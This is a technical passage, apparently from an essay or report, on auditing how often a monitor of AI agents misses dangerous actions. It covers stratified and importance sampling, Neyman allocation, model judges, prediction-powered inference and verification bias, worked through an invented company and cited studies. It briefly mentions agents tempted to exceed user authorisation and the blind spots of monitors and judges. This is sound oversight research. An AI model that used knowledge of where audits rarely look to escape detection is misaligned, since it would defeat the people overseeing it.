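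If a danger type is missing from the labelled data, the estimated miss rate can fall while the true rate rises. Suppose the agents also begin to leak data, 200 times a month, and the monitor blocks half of the leaks as deletions. The estimator has no class for leaks, so it counts the extra 100 blocks as about 114 more deletions, a type the monitor is good at catching. The estimated miss rate falls from 19% to 18%, while the true rate rises to 24%, or 290 misses out of 1,200 dangerous actions.

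## Choosing which deployed actions to audit

To find out whether the monitor's catch rates have fallen since the test, people have to judge whether actions it allowed were dangerous. The invented company has 995,194 allowed actions from one month and can pay to have about 5,000 of them labeled. How close its estimate comes to the true figure of 190 misses depends mostly on which actions it picks. We assume for now that its reviewers label every action correctly.

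Little public evidence from such audits exists. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI has acknowledged that it cannot yet confidently measure how often one of its monitoring systems misses misbehaviour in open-ended real traffic. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* finds that OpenAI and Anthropic both use synthetic attacks to test the monitors that read agents' transcripts afterwards. It concludes that outsiders cannot judge from the published results how effective this monitoring is overall.

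### Simple random sampling

If the company labels 5,000 allowed actions chosen at random, it will find about one miss on average. It has a 38% chance of finding none, in which case it would estimate a miss rate of 0%. In *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, Webber (2012) studied the same problem in searches for legal evidence, where recall is the share of relevant documents that a search finds. He warns that people who grade their own search have a perverse incentive to label fewer documents, because a smaller sample is less likely to include a relevant document they missed.

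Finding no misses does still limit how many there could be. If the month had *M* misses, the chance that 5,000 random labels would find none is about

e^(−5,000 × *M* ÷ 995,194)

This probability drops to 5% when *M* is about 600, so the company can be 95% confident that there were no more than about 600 misses. Given the 810 dangerous actions it blocked, the miss rate could be up to 42%. The rule of three is a common shortcut for this calculation. If *n* randomly chosen actions are labeled and none is a miss, the share of misses is below 3 ÷ *n* with 95% confidence.

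The company would have to label about 131,000 actions to expect to find 25 misses. Its estimate of the miss rate would then have a standard error of about 3 percentage points. At a minute per action, the labelling would take almost 2,200 hours, more than a year's work for one person.

With 5,000 labels, the standard error is about 194 misses, which is larger than the true number of misses. If the company also reviews all its blocked actions and finds that 810 were dangerous, each extra miss raises the miss rate by about 0.08 percentage points, so the standard error of the miss rate is about 16 percentage points.

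### Dividing the allowed actions by score

The company can do better by using the monitor's scores, which it already has for every action. Suppose it divides the allowed actions into three strata by score. The 5,194 actions just below the threshold contain 130 misses, the 90,000 in the middle contain 50, and the 900,000 with low scores contain 10. About one in 40 actions just below the threshold is dangerous, which is more than the 1% at which the company means to block, because the monitor's scores understate the danger of commands that change security settings.

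To estimate the total, the company takes a random sample from each stratum, multiplies the share of misses in the sample by the size of the stratum, and adds up the results:

estimated misses = sum over strata of *N* × (misses found ÷ *n*)

Here *N* is the number of allowed actions in a stratum and *n* is the number of labels spent on it. If *p* is the share of misses in the stratum, the variance of the estimate is approximately

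sum over strata of *N*²*S*² ÷ *n*, where *S*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

The company can choose how to divide its labels among the strata. In a stratum of size *N* with standard deviation *S* and *n* labels, one more label reduces the variance of the estimate by about *N*²*S*² ÷ *n*². If this reduction were larger in one stratum than in another, moving a label there would improve the estimate. At the best allocation, the reductions are therefore equal, so *NS* ÷ *n* is the same in every stratum. Each stratum should get labels in proportion to *NS*. This is called Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934.

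| Score | Allowed actions | Misses | *NS* | Labels | Each miss found counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 5,194 | 130 | 811 | 684 | 7.6 |
| Middle | 90,000 | 50 | 2,121 | 1,787 | 50 |
| Low | 900,000 | 10 | 3,000 | 2,529 | 356 |
| Total | 995,194 | 190 | 5,932 | 5,000 | |

The company can now expect to find 18 misses instead of one, and the standard error falls from 194 misses to 84. It would have to label about 27,000 actions at random to do equally well. Most of the improvement comes from how it divides the labels, as other ways of dividing them show:

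| How the company uses 5,000 labels | Standard error, misses | Standard error, miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 194 | 15.8 points |
| Strata, labels in proportion to size | 193 | 15.6 points |
| Strata, same number of labels in each | 92 | 7.5 points |
| Strata, Neyman allocation | 84 | 6.8 points |

Allocating labels in proportion to stratum size barely helps, because 90% of them still go to the low-scoring actions. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) also found small gains from proportional allocation when estimating language models' performance. Proportional allocation had 91.4% of the mean squared error of random sampling, and equal allocation, which gives every stratum the same number of labels, was hardly better at 90.9%. An approximate Neyman allocation, based on how uncertain a second model was about each question, lowered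 the error to 83.7%. Equal allocation works much better for the company because its monitor's misses are so concentrated near the threshold.

Giving each stratum the same number of labels also worked well for the Reserve Bank of Australia, which uses a language model to find paragraphs about wages in its notes of meetings with businesses. In *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons*, Gray, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) simulated 400,000 paragraphs and drew 1,000 samples of 600, either at random or with 60 from each of ten score bands. Both methods' estimates of the true recall, 95.0%, were correct on average, but they varied much less when the sample was spread over the score bands.

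The paper gives the variance of estimated recall as 0.034 for random sampling and 0.014 for the stratified samples. These are probably standard deviations, because a random sample of 600 would contain about 40 paragraphs on wages, and recall measured on 40 cases has a standard deviation of 0.034. If so, stratifying reduced the variance about sixfold, rather than almost threefold, as the paper reports. The corresponding figure for precision fell less, from 0.045 to 0.036. The simulation assumes that low-scoring paragraphs are very rarely about wages, and a real audit would have to check that assumption.

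Gray and colleagues also give a formula that computes an accuracy score within each band and then averages the scores, weighting each band by its size. A company auditing a monitor should not calculate recall this way. Every band lies entirely above or below the monitor's threshold, so recall is 100% in some bands and 0% in the rest, and the average would only be the share of actions the monitor blocks. The company should add up the weighted catches and the weighted misses across all bands, then divide the catches by the sum of both.

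These standard errors for the miss rate assume that reviewers also check all 4,806 blocked actions. Checking a random 1,000 of them would estimate the number of correct blocks, 810, to within about 50, which adds very little to the uncertainty in the miss rate. The company could then use the other 3,806 labels on allowed actions, reducing the standard error of its miss rate from 6.8 to 5.2 points. In Webber's simulations of 5,000 labels, putting 20% on the retrieved documents and 80% on the rest gave nearly the narrowest intervals for recall across the cases he tried, though it made precision harder to estimate.

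### Why half the labels go to the safest-looking actions

The low-scoring stratum gets 2,529 labels because so many actions there remain unlabelled, even though it has only ten misses and the company has a 97% chance of finding none of them. When misses are rare, *NS* is close to the square root of the stratum's size times its number of misses. The low-scoring stratum has a thirteenth as many misses as the one just below the threshold but 173 times as many actions, so its *NS* is larger.

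If the company somehow knew that the low-scoring actions contained only ten misses, it would do better to skip them. It would underestimate the total by ten and report a miss rate of about 18.2% instead of 19%. But it could use all its labels on the other strata, which would halve the standard error to about 41 misses.

The company can only find out whether low-scoring actions contain misses by labelling some of them. A low score means only that the monitor rated the action as safe, and it may have misjudged what the user had authorised. Suppose the low-scoring actions contained 500 misses. The true miss rate would be 46%, but a company that skipped those actions would still report about 18%. If it labelled 2,529 low-scoring actions, it would have a 75% chance of finding at least one miss.

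Even so, the check is weak. If none of the 2,529 labelled actions is a miss, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1,070 misses among the low-scoring actions, several times as many as in the other two strata together. To lower that limit to 100, the company would have to label 27,000 low-scoring actions and find no misses.

### Importance sampling

The company can also use importance sampling, which gives every action its own probability of selection, based on its score, instead of grouping actions into strata. To estimate the total number of misses, the company gives each miss it finds a weight of 1 divided by its probability of selection, and adds up the weights. If a miss has a 1 in 50 chance of selection, the company finds it one time in 50 and counts it as 50, so on average it counts once. Horvitz and Thompson published this estimator in 1952. The stratified estimate is a special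 case in which all actions in a stratum have the same weight.

The estimate is right on average even if the scores are poor, as long as every action has some chance of selection and the company knows that chance. Poor scores only make the estimate less precise. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses this method every day to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. In the paper's simulation, as the risk scores were made progressively worse at picking out violations, the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, but the confidence intervals became up to 63% wider.

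Selecting actions in direct proportion to their chance of being a miss would give the company a standard error of 194 misses, no better than simple random sampling. Only 263 labels would go to the low-scoring actions, so any miss found there would count as 3,420 misses. Only about 0.3% of audits would find one, but a single such miss would raise the estimated miss rate from about 18% to 82%. Under Neyman allocation, a low-scoring miss would count as 356 and raise the estimate to about 40%.

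The best probability of selecting an action is proportional to the square root of the chance that it is a miss. An action that is 100 times as likely to be a miss should be 10 times as likely to be selected. This follows from the same reasoning as Neyman allocation, with each action as its own stratum.

Favouring high scores too strongly can make the estimate less precise, as Dobi and colleagues show in a simulation. They selected items with probability proportional to the item's number of views multiplied by a power of its risk score. Raising the power from 0, which ignores the score, to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. A power of 2 narrowed it by roughly another 15%, but a power of 4 made it 2.9 times as wide as a power of 1 did. At a power of 4, Kish's effective sample size was only about 1% of the number of labels. They recommend the smallest power that yields enough violations.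 In production, using the scores increased the share of violations in the sample 6- to 11-fold.

Pinterest also adds a small constant to every score so that no item has a zero chance of selection, and it gives items without a score a typical one, such as the day's median. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) estimates how often language models fail at tasks they nearly always get right. It limits the weights by mixing the targeted sample with a simple random one. If the company used 1,000 of its 5,000 labels for a simple random sample of all allowed actions, every action would have at least a 1 in 995 chance of selection, so no single miss could add more than 995 to the estimate.

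### Stratified importance sampling

*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines the two methods. It divides the cases into strata, allocates labels to each stratum in proportion to its size, and samples high-scoring cases more often within each stratum. It uses proportional allocation because Neyman allocation requires each stratum's variance, which a company doesn't know before it has labels.

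Two theorems state when combining stratified sampling with sampling that favours high scores gives a lower mean squared error than either method alone. Both assume that every error has some chance of being selected and that the weighted results have a finite variance. The combination beats plain stratified sampling if favouring high scores lowers the average variance within strata, weighted by stratum size. The variance can therefore rise in some strata, as long as reductions in others outweigh the increase.

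According to the other theorem, the combination does at least as well as plain importance sampling when

sum over strata of (*r* − *w*) × *T* + *V* ≥ 0

Here *r* is the share of labels importance sampling would give a stratum, *w* is the stratum's share of all cases, *T* is the variance of the weighted results within the stratum, and *V* is the variance of error rates between strata.

The proof of this condition contains a mistake. It assumes that the average weighted result in each stratum equals the stratum's error rate, which is true only if *r* equals *w*. In that case, importance sampling already allocates labels in proportion to stratum size, and stratifying can't make the estimate worse. But importance sampling usually gives the riskier strata more than their proportional share of labels, and proportional allocation removes the extra ones. For the invented company, importance sampling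 at the rates in its Neyman allocation would give a standard error of about 84 misses. The Amazon method with the same three strata would give a standard error of 193 if the scores provided no further information within each stratum.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tested the methods on six datasets by measuring how well each estimated a classifier's error rate. The last three columns give relative efficiency, which is the mean squared error of simple random sampling divided by that of the method. A value of 2 means that the method needs about half as many labels:

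| Dataset | Error rate | Labels | Stratified | Importance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial data | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Industrial data | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Digits (pen-based) | 3.78% | 40 | 1.30 | 2.28 | 2.52 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 18.83% | 200 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.66 |
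| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 18.83% | 750 | 1.21 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| Credit default | 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |

The combined method lost to importance sampling on the industrial data with 2,500 labels and on CIFAR-10 with 750, but both differences are well within the margin of error. On CIFAR-10 it did better, at 2.01, when the strata were the classifier's predicted classes instead of brightness levels. It lost more clearly on the pen-based digits with 80 labels, 2.20 to 3.44 with one choice of settings and 1.13 to 1.65 with another.

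The 1.42 for credit default is probably a lucky result. Across the eight sample sizes in the paper's full results for that dataset, the combined method averaged about 1.09, and it did slightly worse than random sampling with 300 labels (0.93) and 600 labels (0.87).

The industrial data most closely resemble an action monitor's traffic, with 342,035 cases and an error rate of 1 in 227. All three methods produce large gains on these data. But the company's misses are 23 times rarer, at 1 in 5,240 allowed actions, and none of the six datasets has an error rate that low.

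Marsigli and Lopez de Haro also tried methods that update the sampling plan as labels arrive. On MNIST with 100 labels, adaptive importance sampling reached an efficiency of 10.31, compared with 8.97 for the combined method in the table. But the combined method reached 14.36 when it favoured high scores more strongly, so changing its settings made more difference than adapting did.

### Planning without knowing where the misses are

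The company's Neyman allocation used the true number of misses in each stratum, which a real company wouldn't know. Estimating the variances from a small pilot sample works badly when misses are rare. With 100 pilot labels in each stratum, the company would expect to find two or three misses just below the threshold, but it would have a 95% chance of finding none in the other two strata. Their estimated variance would then be zero, so all the remaining labels would go to the actions just below the threshold. The company would probably conclude that there were about 130 misses.

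The problem is well known in experiments, where researchers use pilots to decide how many people to assign to each group. *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (Cai and Rafi, 2022) found that a small pilot can make Neyman allocation less precise than an even split, even when the main study is very large. This happens when the groups are about equally variable or when outcomes have heavy tails. Rare misses are an extreme case of heavy tails, because nearly all labels are 0 and a few are 1.

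Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, simulated pilots based on four well-known field experiments. With 30 people in the pilot, the average loss of precision from using the estimated variances was infinite in six of nine set-ups, because a group whose pilot results were all identical received nobody in the main study. For two groups, Yamin proposes a more cautious rule, which calculates a confidence interval for each group's standard deviation and uses the midpoints in Neyman's formula. This keeps the split close to even when the pilot provides little information.

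For a total budget of *n* labels, Yamin suggests a pilot of about *n*^(2/3). That would be about 290 labels for the company, too few to learn much about its two larger strata. The company has little reason to run a pilot, because giving each stratum the same number of labels yields a standard error of 92 misses, compared with 84 under the best allocation. Yamin shows that, with two groups, an even split never has more than twice the variance of the best allocation. The same algebra gives a limit of three times the variance for three strata.

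Alternatively, the company can guess how many misses each stratum contains, perhaps from earlier audits. The guess doesn't have to be very good because the formula uses its square root. If the company guessed that the low-scoring actions contained 40 misses, or only two or three, instead of 10, its standard error would rise only from 84 to 89. It should still set a minimum number of labels for every stratum, in case a guess is far too low.

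Auditors can also change the allocation as labels come in. *TS-Neyman* (2026) draws a plausible variance for each stratum based on the labels so far, then uses these variances to choose where another label would help most. The variance drawn for a stratum can be above zero even if no misses have been found there, so that stratum can still receive more labels. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) notes that *TS-Neyman* also reports severe failures when the allocation simply uses variances estimated from a small pilot.

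Auditors cannot know in advance which strata are safe to ignore. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) reports a dataset in which human labels did not vary within the five lowest score bands. More labels in those bands would have added nothing, but the researchers knew this only because they had human labels for the whole dataset.

### Actions from the same session

Misses are likely to cluster in sessions, which makes auditing whole sessions less precise than auditing the same number of individual actions. Suppose the company's 190 misses come from 38 sessions with five misses each. If it picks 5,000 individual actions at random, the standard error for this month's total is still 194. If it instead picks whole sessions at random until it has 5,000 actions, it finds misses in batches of five, so the standard error rises to about 435 and the chance of finding no misses rises from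 38% to 83%.

Auditing whole sessions may still be better, because a reviewer often has to read the session to judge what the user authorised, and labelling the other actions then takes little extra time. If every session contained 25 allowed actions, reviewers who labelled all of them in 5,000 sessions would cover 125,000 actions and reduce the standard error to about 81.

However, the company has to calculate its interval from the number of sessions, not the number of actions. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (Singh, 2026) dealt with the same issue when predicting unusual episodes in share prices. A single episode could produce up to 20 positive examples, so counting examples overstated the number of independent events. Singh therefore also reported results per episode.

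If the company finds sessions by picking random actions, a session with 200 actions is about 20 times as likely to be selected as one with 10. The weight for everything labelled in a session should therefore be based on the session's chance of selection, not the chance of picking the particular action that led the reviewer to it.

Next month's total is also harder to predict when misses come in groups. If 190 misses arose independently, chance alone would typically change the total by about 14 from month to month, but if they came from 38 sessions with five misses each, it would change by about 31. Even a company that labelled every action this month would still have this uncertainty about next month.

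### Confidence intervals with few misses

The number of misses appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the miss rate. With few misses, this makes the estimate biased and causes it to change in large steps. If the company labels 5,000 allowed actions at random, each miss it finds represents 199 misses among all allowed actions. The estimated miss rate is therefore 0% if it finds no misses, 20% if it finds one, 33% if it finds two and 42% if it finds three. Averaged over many samples, the estimate is about 16%, although the true rate is 19%. Webber gives an example with a larger bias, in which true recall is 25% and the average estimate is 31%.

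The usual confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable here because the company has to estimate the standard error from the same few misses. A typical audit under its Neyman allocation would find 17 misses just below the threshold, one in the middle and none among the low-scoring actions. The estimated miss rate would be 18%, with a 95% interval from about 9% to 27%. But the formula treats the low-scoring stratum as certain to contain no misses, although that stratum is the largest source of uncertainty. Resampling the company's labels (the bootstrap) would not help, because every resample from that stratum would also contain no misses.

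In simulations modelled on legal searches, 95% intervals of this kind contained the true recall only 86% of the time. In a real evaluation, one interval had an upper limit of 107% recall, even though the search had missed several documents that reviewers knew to be relevant.

Webber recommends a Bayesian method that did reach 95%. It works as follows:

1. For each stratum, start with a weak assumption about the share of misses, equivalent to having already seen half a miss and half a safe action. Then add the real labels.
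2. Draw a plausible number of misses for every stratum from the resulting distribution, which is called a beta-binomial, and calculate the miss rate.
3. Repeat this 40,000 times and sort the results. The middle 95% of them is the interval.

For the company's typical audit, this gives an interval from roughly 15% to 58%. The upper end is high because 2,529 labels cannot rule out hundreds of misses among 900,000 low-scoring actions. The upper end also depends on the starting assumption, since half a miss in 2,530 actions corresponds to 178 misses in the whole stratum. The company should publish the counts for each stratum with the interval so readers can see how much of the range comes from strata where nobody found a miss.

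### What to record when drawing the sample

The company should save each action's selection probability when it draws the sample, because it may be unable to reconstruct that probability later. Suppose the company updates its monitor after the audit and calculates the weights from the new scores. A miss sampled from just below the threshold should count as 7.6 misses. If the new monitor gives that action a low score, it would count as 356, about 47 times as many as it should.

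For every daily run, Pinterest stores the sampled items, their weights and labels, and the versions of the policy and the labelling model. When it changes the model that produces the risk scores, it runs the estimate with both the old and new scores and checks that the results agree within their uncertainty. It also flags estimates that depend on a few heavily weighted violations, and experts recheck those items before the company accepts a sudden rise as real.

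Misses found through complaints have no known selection probability, so the company shouldn't mix them with the random sample. It can instead put every action that someone complained about into a separate stratum, label all of them, and give each a weight of 1. The random sample then covers only the other actions.

Weighting can't make up for transcripts that the company deleted before drawing the sample. If it deletes long sessions sooner to save space, for example, its audit will measure the monitor's performance only on shorter ones.

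## When the audit labels are wrong

The example so far assumes that the company's reviewers label every action correctly. If they instead marked 1 in 1,000 safe actions as dangerous, the stratified audit of 5,000 allowed actions would find about 18 real misses and 5 false ones. Two or three of the false ones would probably come from the low-scoring stratum, where each counts as 356 misses. On average, the false misses would add 995 to the estimate for a month that had only 190 real misses.

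### Who labels the actions, and what they can see

Users know best what they meant to authorise, but they approve nearly every prompt and often overlook danger. Outside experts are more likely to notice danger, but they have to infer the user's wishes from the transcript. A model judge, which is a language model that labels actions after the fact, also has to infer those wishes, but it can label every action. Dobi and colleagues report that a language model at Pinterest labels about 100 times as much content as human reviewers, at about 5% of the cost per label.

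*ScopeJudge* provides the most detailed public evidence on expert labels for agent actions. Its dataset has 4,897 tool calls from 100 runs, in which security-testing agents worked on tasks designed to tempt them to exceed what the user had authorised. Five professional penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, labelled every call. They saw the general policy, the user's request and the whole run up to that call, including the agent's reasoning. By majority vote, they judged 7.7% of the calls to be violations.

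The researchers also tested eight language models as judges. When the models saw only the general policy and the proposed call, seven of them caught almost no violations, and the median recall was 0.5%. Adding the user's request raised recall to between 60% and 94%, so anyone who labels an audit needs to see the request. Further context had mixed effects. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 also saw the agent's earlier calls, its precision rose from 42% to 58%, but recall fell from 81% to 43%.

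### How much experts disagree

The five testers were unanimous on 88.1% of the calls. The remaining 11.9%, about 580 calls, outnumber the roughly 380 violations.

High raw agreement is easy to reach when violations are rare. Two people who each marked a random 7.7% of calls as violations would agree 86% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure for several graders, allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

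Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The testers' kappa was 0.64, which here means that any two of them agreed on about 95% of calls.

*ScopeJudge* also compares each tester with the majority of the other four and reports an average F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.78. A tester with 78% precision and 78% recall would overlook 22% of violations and wrongly flag about 1.8% of safe calls. If the invented company's reviewers did no better and labelled every allowed action, they would report about 18,000 false misses. That figure is probably too high, because tasks designed to tempt an agent produce more borderline calls than ordinary work does.

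The best model judge had an F1 of 0.66, with 86% recall and 53% precision, which implies that it flagged 6.4% of safe calls. The researchers kept violations at their natural rate in the runs, because adding more would have made precision unrepresentative of real use. But that rate, 7.7%, comes from tempting tasks. At the invented company's base rate of 1 in 1,000, the same judge would have a precision of about 1.3%.

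### Small error rates and rare misses

Suppose the company uses a much better judge to label all its allowed actions. This judge wrongly flags only 0.1% of the safe ones and recognises 80% of the misses:

| | Judge flags | Judge clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real misses | 152 | 38 | 190 |
| Safe actions | 995 | 994,009 | 995,004 |
| Total | 1,147 | 994,047 | 995,194 |

If the company treated the judge's labels as correct, it would report 1,147 misses and a miss rate of 59% instead of 19%. Raising the judge's recall to 100% would hardly change the reported rate, because almost all of the error comes from the judge's false flags.

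Pinterest has the same problem and tunes its labelling model mainly to avoid false positives. Dobi and colleagues correct their estimate once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured violation rate. To stay below that limit, the company's judge could wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 59,000 safe actions.

Misses that the judge overlooks are harder to notice. The judge may be a similar model to the monitor, read the same input and make the same mistakes about what the user permitted. If it recognised only 57 of the monitor's 190 misses (30%) and made no false flags, the company would report a miss rate of 6.6% instead of the true 19%. If it also made 133 false flags, the company would count 190 misses and report the correct rate, but 70% of those supposed misses would be safe actions.

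Testing the judge on dangerous actions in general would not reveal this weakness. If the judge recognised all 810 dangerous actions that the monitor blocked, its overall recall would be 87%, even though it recognised only 30% of those the monitor missed.

Blind spots can also come from a judge's instructions. In *Catching One in Five*, the judge of a food-ordering agent could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation. It noted suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes described problems with the cart or with confirming an order. It filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. None of them counted as a failure, because the system's pass-or-fail check didn't use the judge's scores. The company should check that its judge has a category for every danger type and that every flag is counted.

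### Getting better labels from people

Reviewers should not know what the monitor decided. *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* warned that a medical test can look better than it is unless doctors interpret it and establish the diagnosis independently. The company can put blocked and allowed actions in one queue and cut off each transcript just before the action would run, since the next line would show whether it did. Reviewers may still have to look things up, such as what a Makefile deletes.

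Hiding the monitor's verdict from reviewers can keep the estimated miss rate accurate even when they are careless. Suppose the monitor blocks 810 of 1,000 dangerous actions and allows 190, a miss rate of 19%. If reviewers overlook half the dangerous actions in both groups, they count 405 catches and 95 misses, which still gives 19%. If they know the verdicts and overlook half the dangerous actions the monitor allowed but none of those it blocked, they count 810 catches and 95 misses, which gives 10.5%.

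People can easily miss half the instances of something rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When only 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51% of those cells on average. Taking the majority vote of seven students made the miss rate slightly worse, because voting reduces misses only if the typical voter spots a cancerous cell more than half the time.

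In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, workers labelled images, 20% of which showed cancerous cells, and received feedback on a separate set with known answers. They missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the feedback images showed them than when 20% did. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped. The monitor's misses are much rarer in the company's audit, about 18 in 5,000, so its reviewers may do worse than the students. The company could mix in known dangerous actions and give reviewers feedback on them, as long as it leaves those actions out of the count.

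A second reviewer should then try to refute every miss the first one reports. In the audit at the start of this section, that means rechecking only about 23 actions, and it would remove most of the false misses. In one batch in *Catching One in Five*, reviewers raised 147 suspected problems, and only 85 survived this kind of challenge. Rechecking reported misses can't find the ones the first reviewer overlooked, so the second reviewer should also label a random sample of the actions the first marked safe, without seeing the first reviewer's labels. If the reviewers still disagree about some actions, the company can publish two miss rates, one counting those actions as dangerous and one counting them as safe.

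### Checking both of the judge's verdicts

A two-phase design uses the judge to decide which actions people label, but takes the count of misses only from people:

1. The judge labels every allowed action.
2. People label all the actions it flags, or a random sample if there are too many.
3. People label a random sample of the actions it clears.
4. The company estimates the total number of misses as in any stratified audit, with the judge's two verdicts as the strata.

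The judge's mistakes make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. With 5,000 human labels, the company can check all 1,147 flagged actions and 3,853 cleared ones. The standard error is about 99 misses, compared with 194 for a simple random sample.

The company can also group the cleared actions by the monitor's score. If the judge is equally good at every score, this lowers the standard error to about 43, half of that from using the scores alone. But if the judge detects only 30% of the misses, the design that doesn't group by score has a standard error of 183, hardly better than random sampling.

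The standard error of 43 is also less reassuring than it looks. About 1,950 of the labels would go to low-scoring actions that the judge had cleared. Even if reviewers found no misses in that sample, the upper limit from the rule of three would still be about 1,400 misses among all such actions, and a better judge wouldn't lower it.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference starts from the judge's verdicts on all the actions and uses human labels on a random sample to correct them. With 1 for dangerous and 0 for safe, the estimator is

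share of misses = judge's average label over all actions + average of (human label − judge's label) in the sample

The second term estimates the judge's bias and removes it, so the result is right on average however bad the judge is. Without this correction, the result can be badly wrong. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) treated predictions as true labels in several real applications, and every resulting confidence interval missed the true value.

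Suppose the judge flags six actions in a random sample of 5,000. Reviewers find that one is a real miss, five are false flags, and the judge overlooked no misses. Five false flags in 5,000 scale up to 995, so the estimate is 1,147 − 995 = 152 misses. It would be 351 with four false flags in the sample and −47 with six.

The standard error is about 453 misses, more than twice what it would be if the company had ignored the judge. For rare events, the method helps if and only if more than half of the judge's flags are correct, and here only 13% are. If the judge made 10 false flags instead of 995, the standard error would fall to about 98.

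A tuned version, called PPI++, gives the judge a weight λ:

share of misses = average human label + λ × (judge's average label over all actions − its average label in the sample)

A λ of 0 ignores the judge, and a λ of 1 gives the original estimator. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ and that a well-chosen λ never does worse than human labels alone. For the company, the best λ is about 0.13, which gives a standard error of 183.

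In practice the company has to estimate λ from the same few labels. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that PPI++ then beats human labels alone only if the judge's labels correlate strongly enough with the human ones. The required correlation depends on the number of human labels, *n*. For normally distributed data it is 1 ÷ √(*n* − 2), or 0.014 with 5,000 labels.

The company's correlation is 0.33, but its data are far from normally distributed, and a sample with about one miss gives almost no information about λ. Mani and colleagues analyse a version that estimates λ on each half of the labels and applies it to the other half. For the company, this version has a standard error of about 214, slightly larger than the standard error from ignoring the judge. Using all the labels both to estimate λ and to apply it biases the estimate and makes the intervals too narrow. *Pro-Active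 Inference* (2026) also found that, on one dataset with rare events, intervals from a related method contained the true value far less often than they should.

The company could instead measure the judge's error rates and apply the base-rate correction described earlier. Even if it knew the judge's recall exactly, estimating the false-flag rate from 5,000 labels would leave a standard error of about 557 misses. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that, in large samples, this correction is always less precise than prediction-powered inference.

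| How the company uses 5,000 human labels | Standard error, misses |
|---|---|
| Correction with the judge's error rates, recall known | 557 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 453 |
| PPI++, λ estimated on half the labels at a time | 214 |
| Simple random sample, no judge | 194 |
| PPI++, best λ known | 183 |
| Two-phase design | 99 |
| Two-phase design, cleared actions divided by score | 43 |

The two-phase design does better because people label the actions most likely to be misses, while the other methods in the table choose actions to label at random. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for calculating in advance how many human labels a prediction-powered estimate would need.

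The judge's old error rates may not carry over to a new agent either. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Mistral Large graded two other models' answers to biology questions. Its recall minus its false-alarm rate was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's.

### Labelling only what something has flagged

Skipping the actions the judge cleared, where reviewers find almost nothing, would cause verification bias again, because the judge would decide which allowed actions get checked. The company would then confirm 152 misses and report a miss rate of 15.8%, or 6.6% if the judge recognised only 57.

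Medical researchers have often made this mistake. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major journals, and another that found it in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* works through an invented example with 500 patients:

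| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Diseased among those biopsied | Estimated diseased in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, a recall of 91%. The usual correction, by Begg and Greenes, scales each group up to its full size, which lowers recall to 57%. When biopsies find few missed cases, a difference of one or two can change the corrected figure substantially. If the biopsies had found two diseased patients with normal scans instead of five, the corrected recall would be 77%, and with just one it would be 87%.

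The correction assumes that the decision to verify a patient depended only on the test result. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* points out that, if this is true, the share of patients with the disease in each test-result group is unbiased even before correction. The assumption fails if doctors also sent patients for biopsy because of other symptoms. It would also fail for the company if reviewers looked mainly at allowed actions that someone had complained about.

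Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, repeat the advice to verify a random share of the people who test negative, and their own data from a prostate cancer study show why. Of the 221 men who tested negative on all three screening tests, only one had a biopsy, and he was chosen because software had found a lesion on his scan. The correction had to treat him as typical of the other 220.

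Giving flagged and cleared actions checks of different quality also causes bias. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes recall look too high. The company would do this if experts reviewed the flagged actions and a cheaper model reviewed the cleared ones.

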